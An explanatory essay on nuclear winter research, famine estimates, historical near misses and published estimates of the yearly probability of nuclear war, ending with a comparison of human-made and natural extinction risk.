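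The first study to work through the whole problem appeared in *Science* in 1983. It is called TTAPS, after the surname initials of Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan. Their main case was a war of 5,000 megatons, more than twice the combined yield of all usable warheads today. They calculated that temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons could bring months of freezing weather if the warheads fell on cities, because the cooling depends more on how much fuel burns on the ground than on the energy of the bombs.

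The TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds and no oceans to warm the coasts. Three-dimensional models soon followed. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), the large studies of the later 1980s moderated the most extreme freezing forecasts but still predicted a global catastrophe.

### The dispute over city fires

Researchers returned to the subject in 2007 to study smaller wars. In 2014, Mills, Toon and colleagues simulated a nuclear war between India and Pakistan that produced 5 million tonnes of soot. In the simulation, the Earth's surface cooled to its lowest average temperature in 1,000 years, and growing seasons became up to 40 days shorter. The soot also heated the stratosphere, which destroyed 20% to 50% of the ozone over populated areas.

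Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, studied the same war in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018) and found no nuclear winter. They used the same climate model as Mills and colleagues but simulated the fireball and the fires, whereas Mills and colleagues had estimated the soot and placed it high in the atmosphere. The table draws on Hess's comparison of the two studies in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020).

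| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel per square centimetre | about 13 to 95 grams in the main target cities | below 1 gram, by their critics' calculation |
| Soot | 5 million tonnes | 3.7 million tonnes |
| Height of the soot at the start | about 9 to 13.5 km | mostly below 9 km |
| Time for the soot to fall to 37% of its starting amount | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |
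| Effect on climate | severe cooling for more than a decade | small effects, mostly within five years |

The Los Alamos group also ran the climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot at the height Mills and colleagues had assumed, and found similar cooling. The two groups agree fairly well about how soot at that height would affect the climate, but disagree about whether it would rise that high.

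In 2019 Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and two colleagues objected that the Los Alamos group had used building data from a suburb of Atlanta, which contained far too little fuel for a firestorm. A firestorm is a fire so intense that its separate flames merge under a single rising column of smoke. It needs at least about 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre, and the neighbourhoods that burned in Hamburg in 1943 had 12 to 47. Robock and his colleagues also objected that the simulated fires lasted only 40 minutes, while the real ones burned for hours, and that the simulated air was dry. In moist air, water vapour condenses in the rising smoke and releases heat, which can push the smoke higher.

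Reisner, Koo and colleagues (2019) answered with new simulations in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* Hess reports that raising the fuel from 1 gram to 4 only doubled the soot, and raising it to 72 increased the soot about sixfold, because the fires ran short of oxygen. The published figures imply that only about 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere, with either little fuel or a lot. The Los Alamos group accepted that they had left out the heat from condensing water, but argued that the condensation could also produce rain that washed out the soot. They also thought they had overestimated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100, since their model turned all the burned fuel into soot. They doubted that firestorms would occur in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete and the blast would bury much of the fuel under rubble.

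The original simulation is weak evidence about India and Pakistan because an American suburb is a poor substitute for the centre of Karachi or Mumbai. The later runs avoid that problem, but they use a fire model that had not yet produced a firestorm. In 2019 Reisner also failed to produce one when simulating a 100-kiloton bomb over Los Angeles or Chicago. Modern cities may not burn that way, or the model may be unable to simulate a firestorm even where one should occur. Testing the model on Hiroshima or Hamburg, where firestorms did happen, would help show which explanation is right. Neither group knows enough about how much of a modern city would burn.

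Ross, a historian, thinks institutional interests explain much of the dispute. University scientists have generally found severe cooling, which makes a nuclear first strike look suicidal even if the enemy never fires back. Scientists at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted it, and their employers benefit from spending on nuclear weapons. These interests are a good reason to want independent checks, but we can't use them to work out how much fuel there is in a city like Mumbai. The Livermore study also doesn't fit this pattern well, because it came from a weapons laboratory and found that a nuclear war could cool the Earth if the cities held enough fuel.

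### An all-out war

In *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2019), Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues simulated a war with 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each. They used an earlier estimate of 180 million tonnes of soot rather than simulating the fires, and lowered it to 150 million to allow for more rain. They spread this soot over the United States and Russia during one week in May.

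In a simulated nuclear war, the Earth's average surface temperature fell by more than 8 °C, and much of the northern hemisphere stayed below freezing in summer. Coupe told the magazine Eos that the cooling approaches 10 °C after two or three years, and that sunlight at the surface falls by about 75% and rainfall by about 58%. At the coldest point of the last ice age, the Earth was only about 5 °C cooler than it is now.

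Coupe and colleagues compared this with a 2007 simulation of the same war in a different climate model. In the older model, the soot particles stayed the same size, and rain could not remove any for the first 24 hours. In the newer one, the particles clumped together and fell out sooner, and rain could remove them from the start. The soot disappeared faster, yet the cooling in the first few years was even greater. Both simulations started with 150 million tonnes of soot, so their agreement is good evidence about the effect of that amount, but not about whether a war would produce that much. A 1990 review by the TTAPS scientists gave a range of 20 to 290 million tonnes for an all-out war between the two Cold War alliances.

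Amounts near the bottom of this range have had much less attention. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, simulated 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot in a Canadian climate model. More than two thirds of the soot stayed fairly low and disappeared within a year. With 12 million tonnes, the world was 0.36 °C warmer in the first summer, because the air heated by the soot sent more warmth down to the ground. Lasting cooling came later, averaging 0.17 °C in years 6 to 15 with 12 million tonnes and 0.62 °C with 24 million. Doubling the soot more than tripled the long-term cooling because a larger share of the soot rises into the high stratosphere when there is more of it. The paper is a preprint, and the model represents the stratosphere only coarsely, so other models need to confirm the result.

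### From cooling to famine

Xia and colleagues combined a climate model with crop and fishery models to estimate how many people could eat after six possible wars. Five are between India and Pakistan, and the other is the all-out war with 4,400 warheads.

| Soot in millions of tonnes | Warheads | Yield of each in kilotons | Immediate deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
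| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every case, famine would kill many more people than the explosions, and most of the victims would live in countries that nobody had attacked. With 5 million tonnes of soot, crops would produce 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger fall than any since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, the loss would reach about 90% in the third and fourth years. Wild fish couldn't fill the gap, because the world grows 24 times as much crop as it catches wild fish, measured by dry weight.

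These numbers depend heavily on what people do. Xia and colleagues assume that all trade in food stops, that people eat the stored food in the first year, and that farmers give people half of the grain they would have fed to animals. They also assume that each country feeds as many people as it can and gives the rest nothing. They use the 2010 population of the countries they studied, 6.7 billion, and do not subtract the people who die in the explosions, so we cannot simply add the last two columns.

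Stopping trade would be deadly even without any cooling. In the same calculation, about 5% of people, or some 350 million, have no food if trade stops and harvests stay normal. Lost trade therefore probably accounts for much of the figure in the first row. The war with 47 million tonnes of soot leaves enough food for everyone if people eat all the grain normally fed to animals, waste nothing and share food equally across the world. Nobody expects such perfect cooperation after a nuclear war, but it means that the survival of 2.5 billion people could depend on politics. With 150 million tonnes, there is too little food for everyone even with perfect sharing.

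The study also leaves out things that would make matters worse. Farmers would be short of fuel and fertiliser, and some fields would receive fallout or strong ultraviolet light. It also leaves out hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little sunlight, which could help.

### How well do we know the chain?

The US Congress asked for an independent review of this research, which the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The report sets out four hypothetical wars for future studies to use, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The committee assumed each country would fire about half its arsenal and keep the rest to deter others. Its instructions excluded fallout. It did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how much cooling or how many deaths any of the four wars would cause.

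The National Academies committee found that scientists understand the climate fairly well, but know much less about how leaders would use their weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would react. Uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. The committee therefore recommended that several research teams run different models on the same cases, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

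A rough calculation shows how the uncertainties compound. The original estimate is 150 million tonnes of soot from 4,400 warheads. If the war involves 2,000 warheads, the largest of the committee's cases, the soot falls to about 68 million tonnes. If only half of those warheads hit cities, it falls to 34 million. If only a tenth as much soot rises above the rain as the original estimate assumed, roughly the Los Alamos view, about 3 million tonnes remain. Each change is defensible, and together they turn the worst famine in the table into something milder than the first row. One could also argue for higher numbers, because the average American or Russian warhead is more powerful than 100 kilotons and a war that starts small may grow.

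A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war. It may narrow the range of estimates for the fires, but it cannot predict how many warheads a government will use.

### Would anyone survive?

In the worst case that Xia and colleagues studied, about 1.4 billion people would still have enough food after two years. More would die later, because the harvest would get worse in the third and fourth years. But a tenth of today's crops could feed several hundred million people, if the food reached them.

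The survivors would not be spread evenly. In the worst case, fewer than a quarter of people in most countries survive the second year. Australia does much better because wheat supplies almost half of its calories once trade stops, and its wheat harvest in the model grows or falls only a little. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. Australia might be attacked because it is an American ally and hosts American military facilities, and both countries would probably have to deal with many refugees. Neither problem seems likely to leave the whole region empty.

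Even minor food sources could feed enough people for humanity to survive. Wild sea fish provide only 0.5% of the world's calories, but that is enough to feed about 50 million people. In the worst case, plankton growth would fall by 37%. If the catch fell by the same proportion, it could still feed about 30 million people, as long as they had boats and fuel. Mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria would add to this, and communities that had prepared could start producing them before their stores ran out.

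Humanity could avoid extinction with a small number of survivors. A rule of thumb in conservation biology is that a population needs about 50 breeding adults to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and about 500 to keep its genetic diversity over the long term. The real numbers would be higher, because some people have no children and a small group can die out through bad luck. Still, if a war and its aftermath killed 99.99% of the 8 billion people alive today, about 800,000 would remain. They could die out only if nearly every group of survivors failed separately, or if something else killed them all.

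The collapse of trade and government would kill many people who might have survived the cold. The National Academies warn that a local shock could spread through global supply chains, financial systems and communication networks. People in large cities depend on these systems completely. Subsistence farmers and fishing communities depend on them much less, so social collapse would add least to the death toll in the remote places where the last survivors would probably live.

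### Is extinction very unlikely, or only unproven?

Luke Oman, who worked on the 2007 simulation, estimated in a 2012 interview with the researcher Carl Shulman that 150 million tonnes of soot would have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. He based this partly on the Toba eruption, which humans survived with only simple technology. Ord also thinks extinction unlikely. In *The Precipice* he argues that New Zealand and south-eastern Australia would probably escape the worst of a nuclear winter, and that it is hard to see why they would not keep most of their technology and institutions.

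The best-known statement on the other side appeared alongside the TTAPS paper in 1983, when Paul Ehrlich, Sagan and eighteen other scientists wrote that the population might fall to prehistoric levels or below, and that human extinction "cannot be excluded". They were considering the combined effects of freezing, darkness, radiation and ultraviolet light after a war larger than today's arsenals could support. More recently, in Rutgers University's *Nuclear Winter Would Threaten Nearly Everyone on Earth*, Robock said that famine would threaten nearly all of the Earth's 7.7 billion people. His claim is about how many people would be in danger, so it is compatible with hundreds of millions surviving.

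The two sides are partly answering different questions. Oman and Ord ask what would probably happen, while Ehrlich and his colleagues ask whether anyone can rule out the worst case. Hess argues that governments should assume the worst case when so many lives are at stake. That may be sensible policy, but it does not make the worst case more probable.

The strongest reason for caution is that nobody has modelled all the harms together. The famine study omits ultraviolet light and fallout, the climate models omit disease and further wars, and each of these harms could worsen the others. Arsenals could also grow again, as they did before 1986. When an estimate is as low as 1 in 100,000, the chance of a serious mistake in the reasoning matters more than the number itself. Toba is also an imperfect guide, because soot blocks sunlight for longer than volcanic haze does.

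Even so, extinction seems very unlikely with today's arsenals. The harms would have to reach Tasmania, Patagonia and small Pacific islands, and keep killing people there for many years. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs probably put tens of billions of tonnes of soot into the air, at least a hundred times as much as the worst nuclear war in these studies, and many land animals survived. No one has yet described a convincing way for a nuclear war to kill the last few hundred thousand people.

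### Would civilisation recover?

A permanent collapse is also an existential catastrophe, and it is harder to judge. Bostrom once worried that survivors might lack the accessible fuel and ore they needed to rebuild, but later argued that they probably would rebuild. Both views have some merit. Survivors would find less coal and oil near the surface than people did in the eighteenth century. But they would have millions of tonnes of refined metal in the ruins, along with books, seeds and tools, and they would know that electricity and vaccines are possible.

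Survivors might not have to start from nothing. New Zealand has about 5 million people, exports much more food than it eats, and gets most of its electricity from rivers, wind and underground heat. It imports most of its medicines, machinery and fuel, so it would lose much of its modern technology within a few years. It could probably remain a literate farming society with some electricity, which would be a much better starting point than our ancestors had. Europe recovered after the Black Death killed a third to a half of its people in the fourteenth century, but the worst nuclear famine would kill a larger share almost everywhere, and the cold would last for years.

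Survivors would also have a very long time to rebuild. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, so a dark age of ten thousand years would delay civilisation's recovery but not rule it out. The loss would be permanent only if something kept preventing recovery, such as a lack of usable energy, a lasting tyranny, or new wars each time people became able to fight them.

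## How likely is a nuclear war?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so nobody can work out the probability of a nuclear war by counting past ones. Researchers instead study how a war could start, how close the world has come, and what well-informed people expect. Their estimates of the annual probability range from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 50, partly because the estimates cover different events.

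### How a war could start

A leader could order a nuclear attack deliberately, with accurate information. The threat of retaliation makes this hard to justify against a country whose weapons would survive the attack. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) lists reasons a leader might do it anyway, such as to strike before an expected attack, to save the regime or an ally, to force an enemy to give way, or to use weapons before the enemy destroys them. Some leaders might also believe a limited strike would frighten the other side into stopping.

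A conventional war between nuclear-armed countries could also escalate into a nuclear war. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, asked 36 experts how imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China might develop. The experts generally thought the first nuclear explosion would most likely be a test or a demonstration, meant to show resolve without killing many people.

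A false alarm could lead one country to "retaliate" against an attack that never happened. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, call this inadvertent war. The United States and Russia both keep the option to launch missiles before an incoming attack lands, because the attack might destroy their ability to give orders. Their leaders would have up to half an hour to decide whether to launch if the incoming missiles came from another continent, and almost no time if a submarine fired them from close to the coast.

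Finally, a commander could launch a weapon without permission, or a weapon could explode by accident. Some commanders may not need permission, because their government has authorized them in advance. These routes to nuclear war often overlap in a crisis, as they did in 1962.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, while some of his advisers pressed for air strikes and an invasion. They did not know that Soviet troops on the island already had nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons and might have used them against an invading army.

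On 27 October, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The United States had told Moscow it would use this signal, but the crew apparently never received the message. B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow for days, the batteries were nearly flat, and parts of the submarine were hotter than 45 °C.

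Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the Soviet submarine B-59, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped to calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Arkhipov said the most dangerous moment came after it surfaced, when an American plane fired close to the submarine and Savitsky briefly thought it was under attack. Other Soviet submariners doubt that Savitsky ever seriously considered using the torpedo. But in both accounts the warning signals failed, and a nuclear attack depended on the judgement of a few exhausted men.

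The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy later told his aide Theodore Sorensen that the odds of the Soviet Union going to war had seemed "between one out of three and even". Bunn gives only the lower figure. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought the risk was closer to 1 in 100. The two men had attended the same meetings, and neither knew about the torpedo at the time. The large difference between their estimates shows how little even the best-placed witnesses can tell us about the true odds.

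### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, followed by four more. US-Soviet relations were very bad. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board.

The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a malfunction because he thought the Americans would start a war with hundreds of missiles, not five, and because he distrusted the new satellite system. The ground radars showed nothing, but real missiles would not yet have risen above their horizon. It later turned out that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

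Petrov ended the danger early, but he may not have been the last safeguard. He could not have launched anything himself. If he had reported an attack, more senior officers would have examined the warning and might have waited for the radars to confirm it.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine. A single missile could have been the start of a larger attack, because a nuclear explosion high above the country might have blinded Russian radars.

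Norway had announced the rocket launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. Their warning went to President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear launch. The crews kept tracking the rocket and within minutes saw that it was not heading for Russia.

GCRI's *New Paper* cites the incident as a case in which inadvertent war came close even after the Cold War. The incident does show that a routine mistake in passing on a letter could send a false alarm to the head of state. It is less clear that Yeltsin came close to launching, because Russia was on fairly good terms with the West and he had little reason to expect an attack.

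### Do near misses show danger or working safeguards?

People who trust the safeguards point out that they have worked every time. From 1977 to 1983, according to records used by Barrett and colleagues, the American warning system produced 999 false signals that officers had to investigate, between 43 and 255 a year. Only six went on to the next level of alarm, and none led to a launch.

It might seem that so many harmless alarms prove the system safe, or that so many alarms prove it dangerous. In fact, the count alone says very little about the yearly risk. Suppose we begin with no idea how likely an alarm is to cause a launch, and treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After *n* alarms and no launches, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). For the 999 minor alarms that is about 1 in 1,000 per alarm, and for the six serious ones it is 1 in 8. But there were 143 minor alarms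 a year and fewer than one serious alarm, so the yearly risk comes out at 14% in one case and 11% in the other. More alarms mean more chances of disaster, but also more evidence that each alarm is harmless, and the two nearly cancel out. (Both results are far too high, because they use only seven years of evidence and a very pessimistic starting point.)

A close call is stronger evidence of danger when fewer safeguards were left. In the 1983 alarm, several more people after Petrov could have stopped a launch, but on the submarine B-59 there may have been only one or two. The B-59 incident is therefore better evidence of danger, even though the 1983 alarm is better known.

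Safeguards can also weaken together. In a crisis, leaders expect an attack, forces are on higher alert, and officers have less time to check alarms. Bunn cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that accidents are more likely during a crisis and more likely to make it worse. The hundreds of alarms that officers dismissed in quiet years are therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to one during a war.

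The list of near misses is also unreliable. The story of the B-59 torpedo did not become widely known until 2002, and governments may still be keeping other incidents secret. But witnesses and journalists have some reason to make an incident sound more dangerous than it was.

### What does the long peace show?

We can apply the track-record argument to nuclear war, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did to natural extinction. By late 2026 the world had gone 81 years without a nuclear attack. With the same relative likelihood of 0.1, the upper bound on the risk is 2.303/81, or about 2.8% a year.

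The upper bound of 2.8% a year is very weak, because a steady risk that high would make a nuclear war 94% likely over a century. The chance of 81 years without a nuclear war would be 44% at a risk of 1% a year and 92% at 0.1%, so the record is compatible with both. The first decade is also weak evidence, because arsenals were still small.

The observation selection effect matters less for nuclear war than for extinction, because a nuclear war would probably leave many survivors who would know it had happened.

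### Fault trees and chains of events

When a disaster has never happened, engineers often estimate the chance of each failure that could lead to it, as they do for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. Hellman applies this method to the failure of nuclear deterrence in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, but warns that a thorough version needs much more research.

The engineer Martin Hellman set out a simple chain in his 2008 article *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started a major crisis, or 6% a year, and assumed that one in three would do so. This gives a crisis like the Cuban one every 50 years, or 2% a year. He then put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and the chance that this leads to full-scale war also at 10% to 50%. Multiplying the numbers gives

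0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002 at the low end, and 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 at the high end,

or between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200 a year. The calculation leaves out wars that start in any other way. Its last two numbers are judgements, and together they account for the whole twenty-five-fold range.

Barrett and colleagues built a more detailed model of one route to nuclear war, an American or Russian launch in response to a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The model multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen for war to start, and adds the rates of alarms that could each lead to war on their own.

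The model is based on the American warning procedure, on the assumption that the Russian one is similar. A signal from one type of sensor starts an investigation. If a second type agrees, officers hold a more serious conference, and if they are confident that the attack is real, they call the president. In the model, leaders in calm periods consider a launch only after warnings from both satellites and radar. In a crisis, a single warning may be enough if nobody can explain it in time.

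The time leaders have to decide has a large effect. In the model, the time needed to explain a false alarm varies at random around an average *y*. If leaders have *w* minutes, the chance that they still have no explanation is e^(−*w*/*y*). If the average were two minutes, for example, 0.7% of false alarms would remain unexplained after ten minutes and 8% after five, about twelve times as many.

In their June 2013 preprint, Barrett and colleagues estimate a median risk of 0.9% a year and a mean of 2%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3% and the mean to 1%. In the model, crises therefore account for about half of the mean risk, although the two countries are in a crisis less than one day in 500.

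These figures may be too high. No president is known to have ordered a launch in response to a false warning, so the model starts by assuming that all probabilities of a president doing so after receiving one are equally plausible. A few harmless alarms do not lower the estimate very much. However, the model also omits many possible failures, and Barrett and colleagues advise readers to focus more on the ranges than on any single result.

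The model is more useful for comparing safety measures, because the same doubtful assumptions affect both sides of the comparison. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If each country secretly took its missiles off alert half of the time, it would fall to about 0.5%.

### What forecasters expect

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of nuclear experts. The researchers asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% among members of the public. Those who gave low estimates stressed that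 deterrence has held since 1945 and that killing so many people would probably require attacks on several large cities.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers soon became known. Nobody has a record of correctly forecasting nuclear wars, so we can't tell whether superforecasters' skill extends to forecasting them.

Individual estimates also vary widely around the medians. A quarter of the experts gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave at least 18.5%. Kwong and colleagues report that in March 2022 eight excellent forecasters estimated a Londoner's chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in the next month. Their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

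Kwong and colleagues found even wider disagreement at their own workshops. Each scenario began with 25 deaths in 2029, and participants estimated the chance of each step from there to a nuclear attack on an American state. In one scenario involving China, the highest and lowest results differed by a factor of about 100 billion billion. Small differences at each step can produce a gap this large because the chances are multiplied together. For example, the chance of completing five steps is 1 in 100,000 if each has a 10% chance, but 1 in 10 billion if each has a 1% chance.

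The participants also disagreed about the most likely path to an all-out war, though each tended to be confident in one. In about two thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war was most likely to end after the adversary's first use of nuclear weapons in the region, less likely to end after American use, and least likely to reach an American state.

Interez's *450 „expertov" má predpoveď o roku 2036* reports on a later survey of 447 people by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. In late 2025, 78.5% of them expected no country to use nuclear weapons in a conflict in the next ten years. This does not mean that they put the risk at 21.5%, because someone who thinks the chance of nuclear war is 40% should still answer that it probably won't happen.

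### Why the figures are hard to compare

The table compares the main estimates. Williams and colleagues' review of earlier work includes both US Senator Lugar's 2005 survey and the 2022 forecasting tournament. The 2022 figure for full-scale war comes from Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, which combined professional forecasters' judgements.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability | Average per year |
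|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey | Nuclear attack anywhere, including by terrorists | 10 years from 2005 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch after a false alarm | One year | 0.9% (median) or 2% (mean) | the same |
| Hellman's 2008 article | Full-scale war after a crisis like the Cuban one | One year | 0.02% to 0.5% | the same |
| Metaculus | Full-scale nuclear war | 2022 | 0.35% | the same |
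| Williams and colleagues | More than 10 million deaths | 2024 to 2045 | 5% (experts) or 1% (superforecasters) | 0.25% or 0.05% |
| 2022 tournament | At least 10% of humanity killed | 2022 to 2100 | 8% (experts) or 4% (superforecasters) | 0.11% or 0.05% |

A nuclear attack of any size is more likely than one that kills 10 million people, which is more likely than one that kills a tenth of humanity. Most people who answered the Lugar survey expected terrorists to carry out the attack, so its estimate of a 20% chance of an attack within ten years is hardly an estimate of the chance of war. No such attack happened in those ten years, but that does not prove the estimate wrong, since an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen.

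Some of the disagreement is real. Williams and colleagues also asked how likely a false alarm in any country is to cause a nuclear explosion by 2030. The experts' median was 1.3%, or about 0.25% a year, and the superforecasters' was 0.1%, or about 0.02% a year. Barrett and colleagues give a median of 0.9% a year for the United States and Russia alone. That estimate covers a narrower event and should be lower, but it is several times higher than the experts' and about 45 times higher than the superforecasters'.

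The 2024 survey gives the most useful figures for a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people, because its question stated the event and the date clearly and many specialists answered it. Its range of 0.05% to 0.25% per year is consistent with the decades without a nuclear war, but a much higher figure would be too. Scouras (2019) writes in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that such assessments rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

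### The danger in late 2026

The survey took place in 2024, before several changes for the worse. The New START treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement, so Russia and the United States could now add stored warheads to their existing missiles. China's arsenal is growing and has never been subject to a treaty limit. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in its *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that the risk of nuclear war was higher than at any time since the Cold War. His organisation campaigns for arms control, but the expiry of the treaty and the growth of China's arsenal are not in dispute.

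India and Pakistan, two of the nine nuclear-armed countries, fought each other in 2025. According to Bunn, the clash involved the first large-scale air combat and missile and drone strikes between nuclear-armed countries. Both governments stopped after a few days. The clash could mean that nuclear weapons made them cautious, or that they have become more willing to take risks because earlier crises ended safely.

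The best-known recent estimate of nuclear danger comes from Russia's war in Ukraine. According to a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, quoted by Kwong and colleagues, American intelligence agencies judged in 2022 that Russia was 50% likely to use a tactical nuclear weapon if Ukrainian forces surrounded its troops in Kherson. Bunn gives the same percentage but names a threat to Crimea as the trigger. Russia withdrew its troops from the city of Kherson that November, so the estimate was never tested.

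More countries may also decide they need nuclear weapons. According to Bunn, the 2025 war greatly reduced Iran's nuclear capabilities but the 2026 war did not, and both probably gave Iran more reason to want a bomb. He guesses Iran is now more likely to have one within ten years. It still has enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs. North Korea last tested a nuclear weapon in 2017, and Bunn considers another test possible. In October 2025 President Trump announced the United States would resume testing, but his energy secretary then said the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions.

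Militaries have also begun to use AI in parts of their nuclear command systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues convincingly that no leader would hand over the decision to launch. American law calls for human control of that decision, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 to maintain human control. But a leader could act on a machine's mistake. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that people under stress tend to trust a computer's analysis over their own judgement, and Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could overwhelm leaders with information and speed up a crisis. AI might also help officers recognise false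 alarms sooner. Whether it makes an inadvertent war more likely depends largely on whether it reduces the time leaders have to decide by more than it reduces the time needed to explain an alarm.

The best-known summary of these dangers is the Doomsday Clock, which a panel of experts sets each year. It stands at 85 seconds to midnight in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026), the closest it has ever been. The setting reflects the panel's judgement about climate change, biological threats and new technologies as well as nuclear weapons, and does not measure the probability of war. The clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis, which ended before the panel could have moved it.

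## How much greater is human-made risk than natural risk?

In a 2015 talk, Ord argued that human activity causes at least ten times as much extinction risk as nature. The estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice* implied that human-made existential risk was about 1,700 times as great as natural existential risk. His view of natural risk had changed much less than this ratio. Humanity's long survival keeps estimates of natural extinction risk low, so most of the disagreement about the ratio is about the size of human-made risk.

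### What the nuclear age rules out

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, so rival countries have now had nuclear weapons for 77 years without anyone causing human extinction. We can apply the survival formula to this period as we did to natural risk. At a relative likelihood of 0.1, the upper bound on the yearly risk of extinction is

2.303 / 77 = 0.030

or about 3% a year. The matching bound on natural risk, 1 in 87,000 a year, is about 2,600 times lower because 200,000 years is about 2,600 times as long as 77. A steady risk of 3% a year would make extinction 95% likely within a century, and hardly anyone thinks the danger is that great. The nuclear record therefore excludes only rates that few people believed in to start with.

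This weak bound is not evidence that the risk is high. The first iPhone went on sale 19 years ago, and the same formula only lets us rule out a risk above 12% a year that smartphones will wipe out humanity. That number is large because smartphones are new. An estimate of nuclear risk has to start from other evidence, such as what the weapons can destroy and how close leaders have come to using them.

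### How deadly would a nuclear war have to be?

The yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war is the yearly chance of a war multiplied by the chance that a war kills everyone. Suppose the chance of a war is 1% a year, which is within the range of published estimates. To find how deadly wars would have to be for the nuclear risk to exceed the tightest bound on natural risk, we divide that bound by 1%:

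(1/870,000) / 0.01 = 1/8,700

If more than 1 in 8,700 nuclear wars ended in extinction, nuclear weapons would be a greater extinction risk than all natural hazards together. The threshold rises to 1 in 870 under the looser bound on natural risk, 1 in 87,000. The table also includes two lower rates of nuclear war, the expert and superforecaster medians from the 2024 survey for a war that kills more than 10 million people.

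| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Share of wars needed to exceed 1 in 870,000 a year | Share needed to exceed 1 in 87,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 870 |
| 0.25% | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 220 |
| 0.05% | 1 in 440 | 1 in 44 |

Luke Oman estimated that a nuclear war producing 150 million tonnes of soot would have a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 chance of causing human extinction, which is below all of these thresholds. Most possible nuclear wars would produce less soot. Even if a war that bad happened in 1% of years, his higher figure would give an extinction risk of 1 in a million a year, slightly below the tightest bound.

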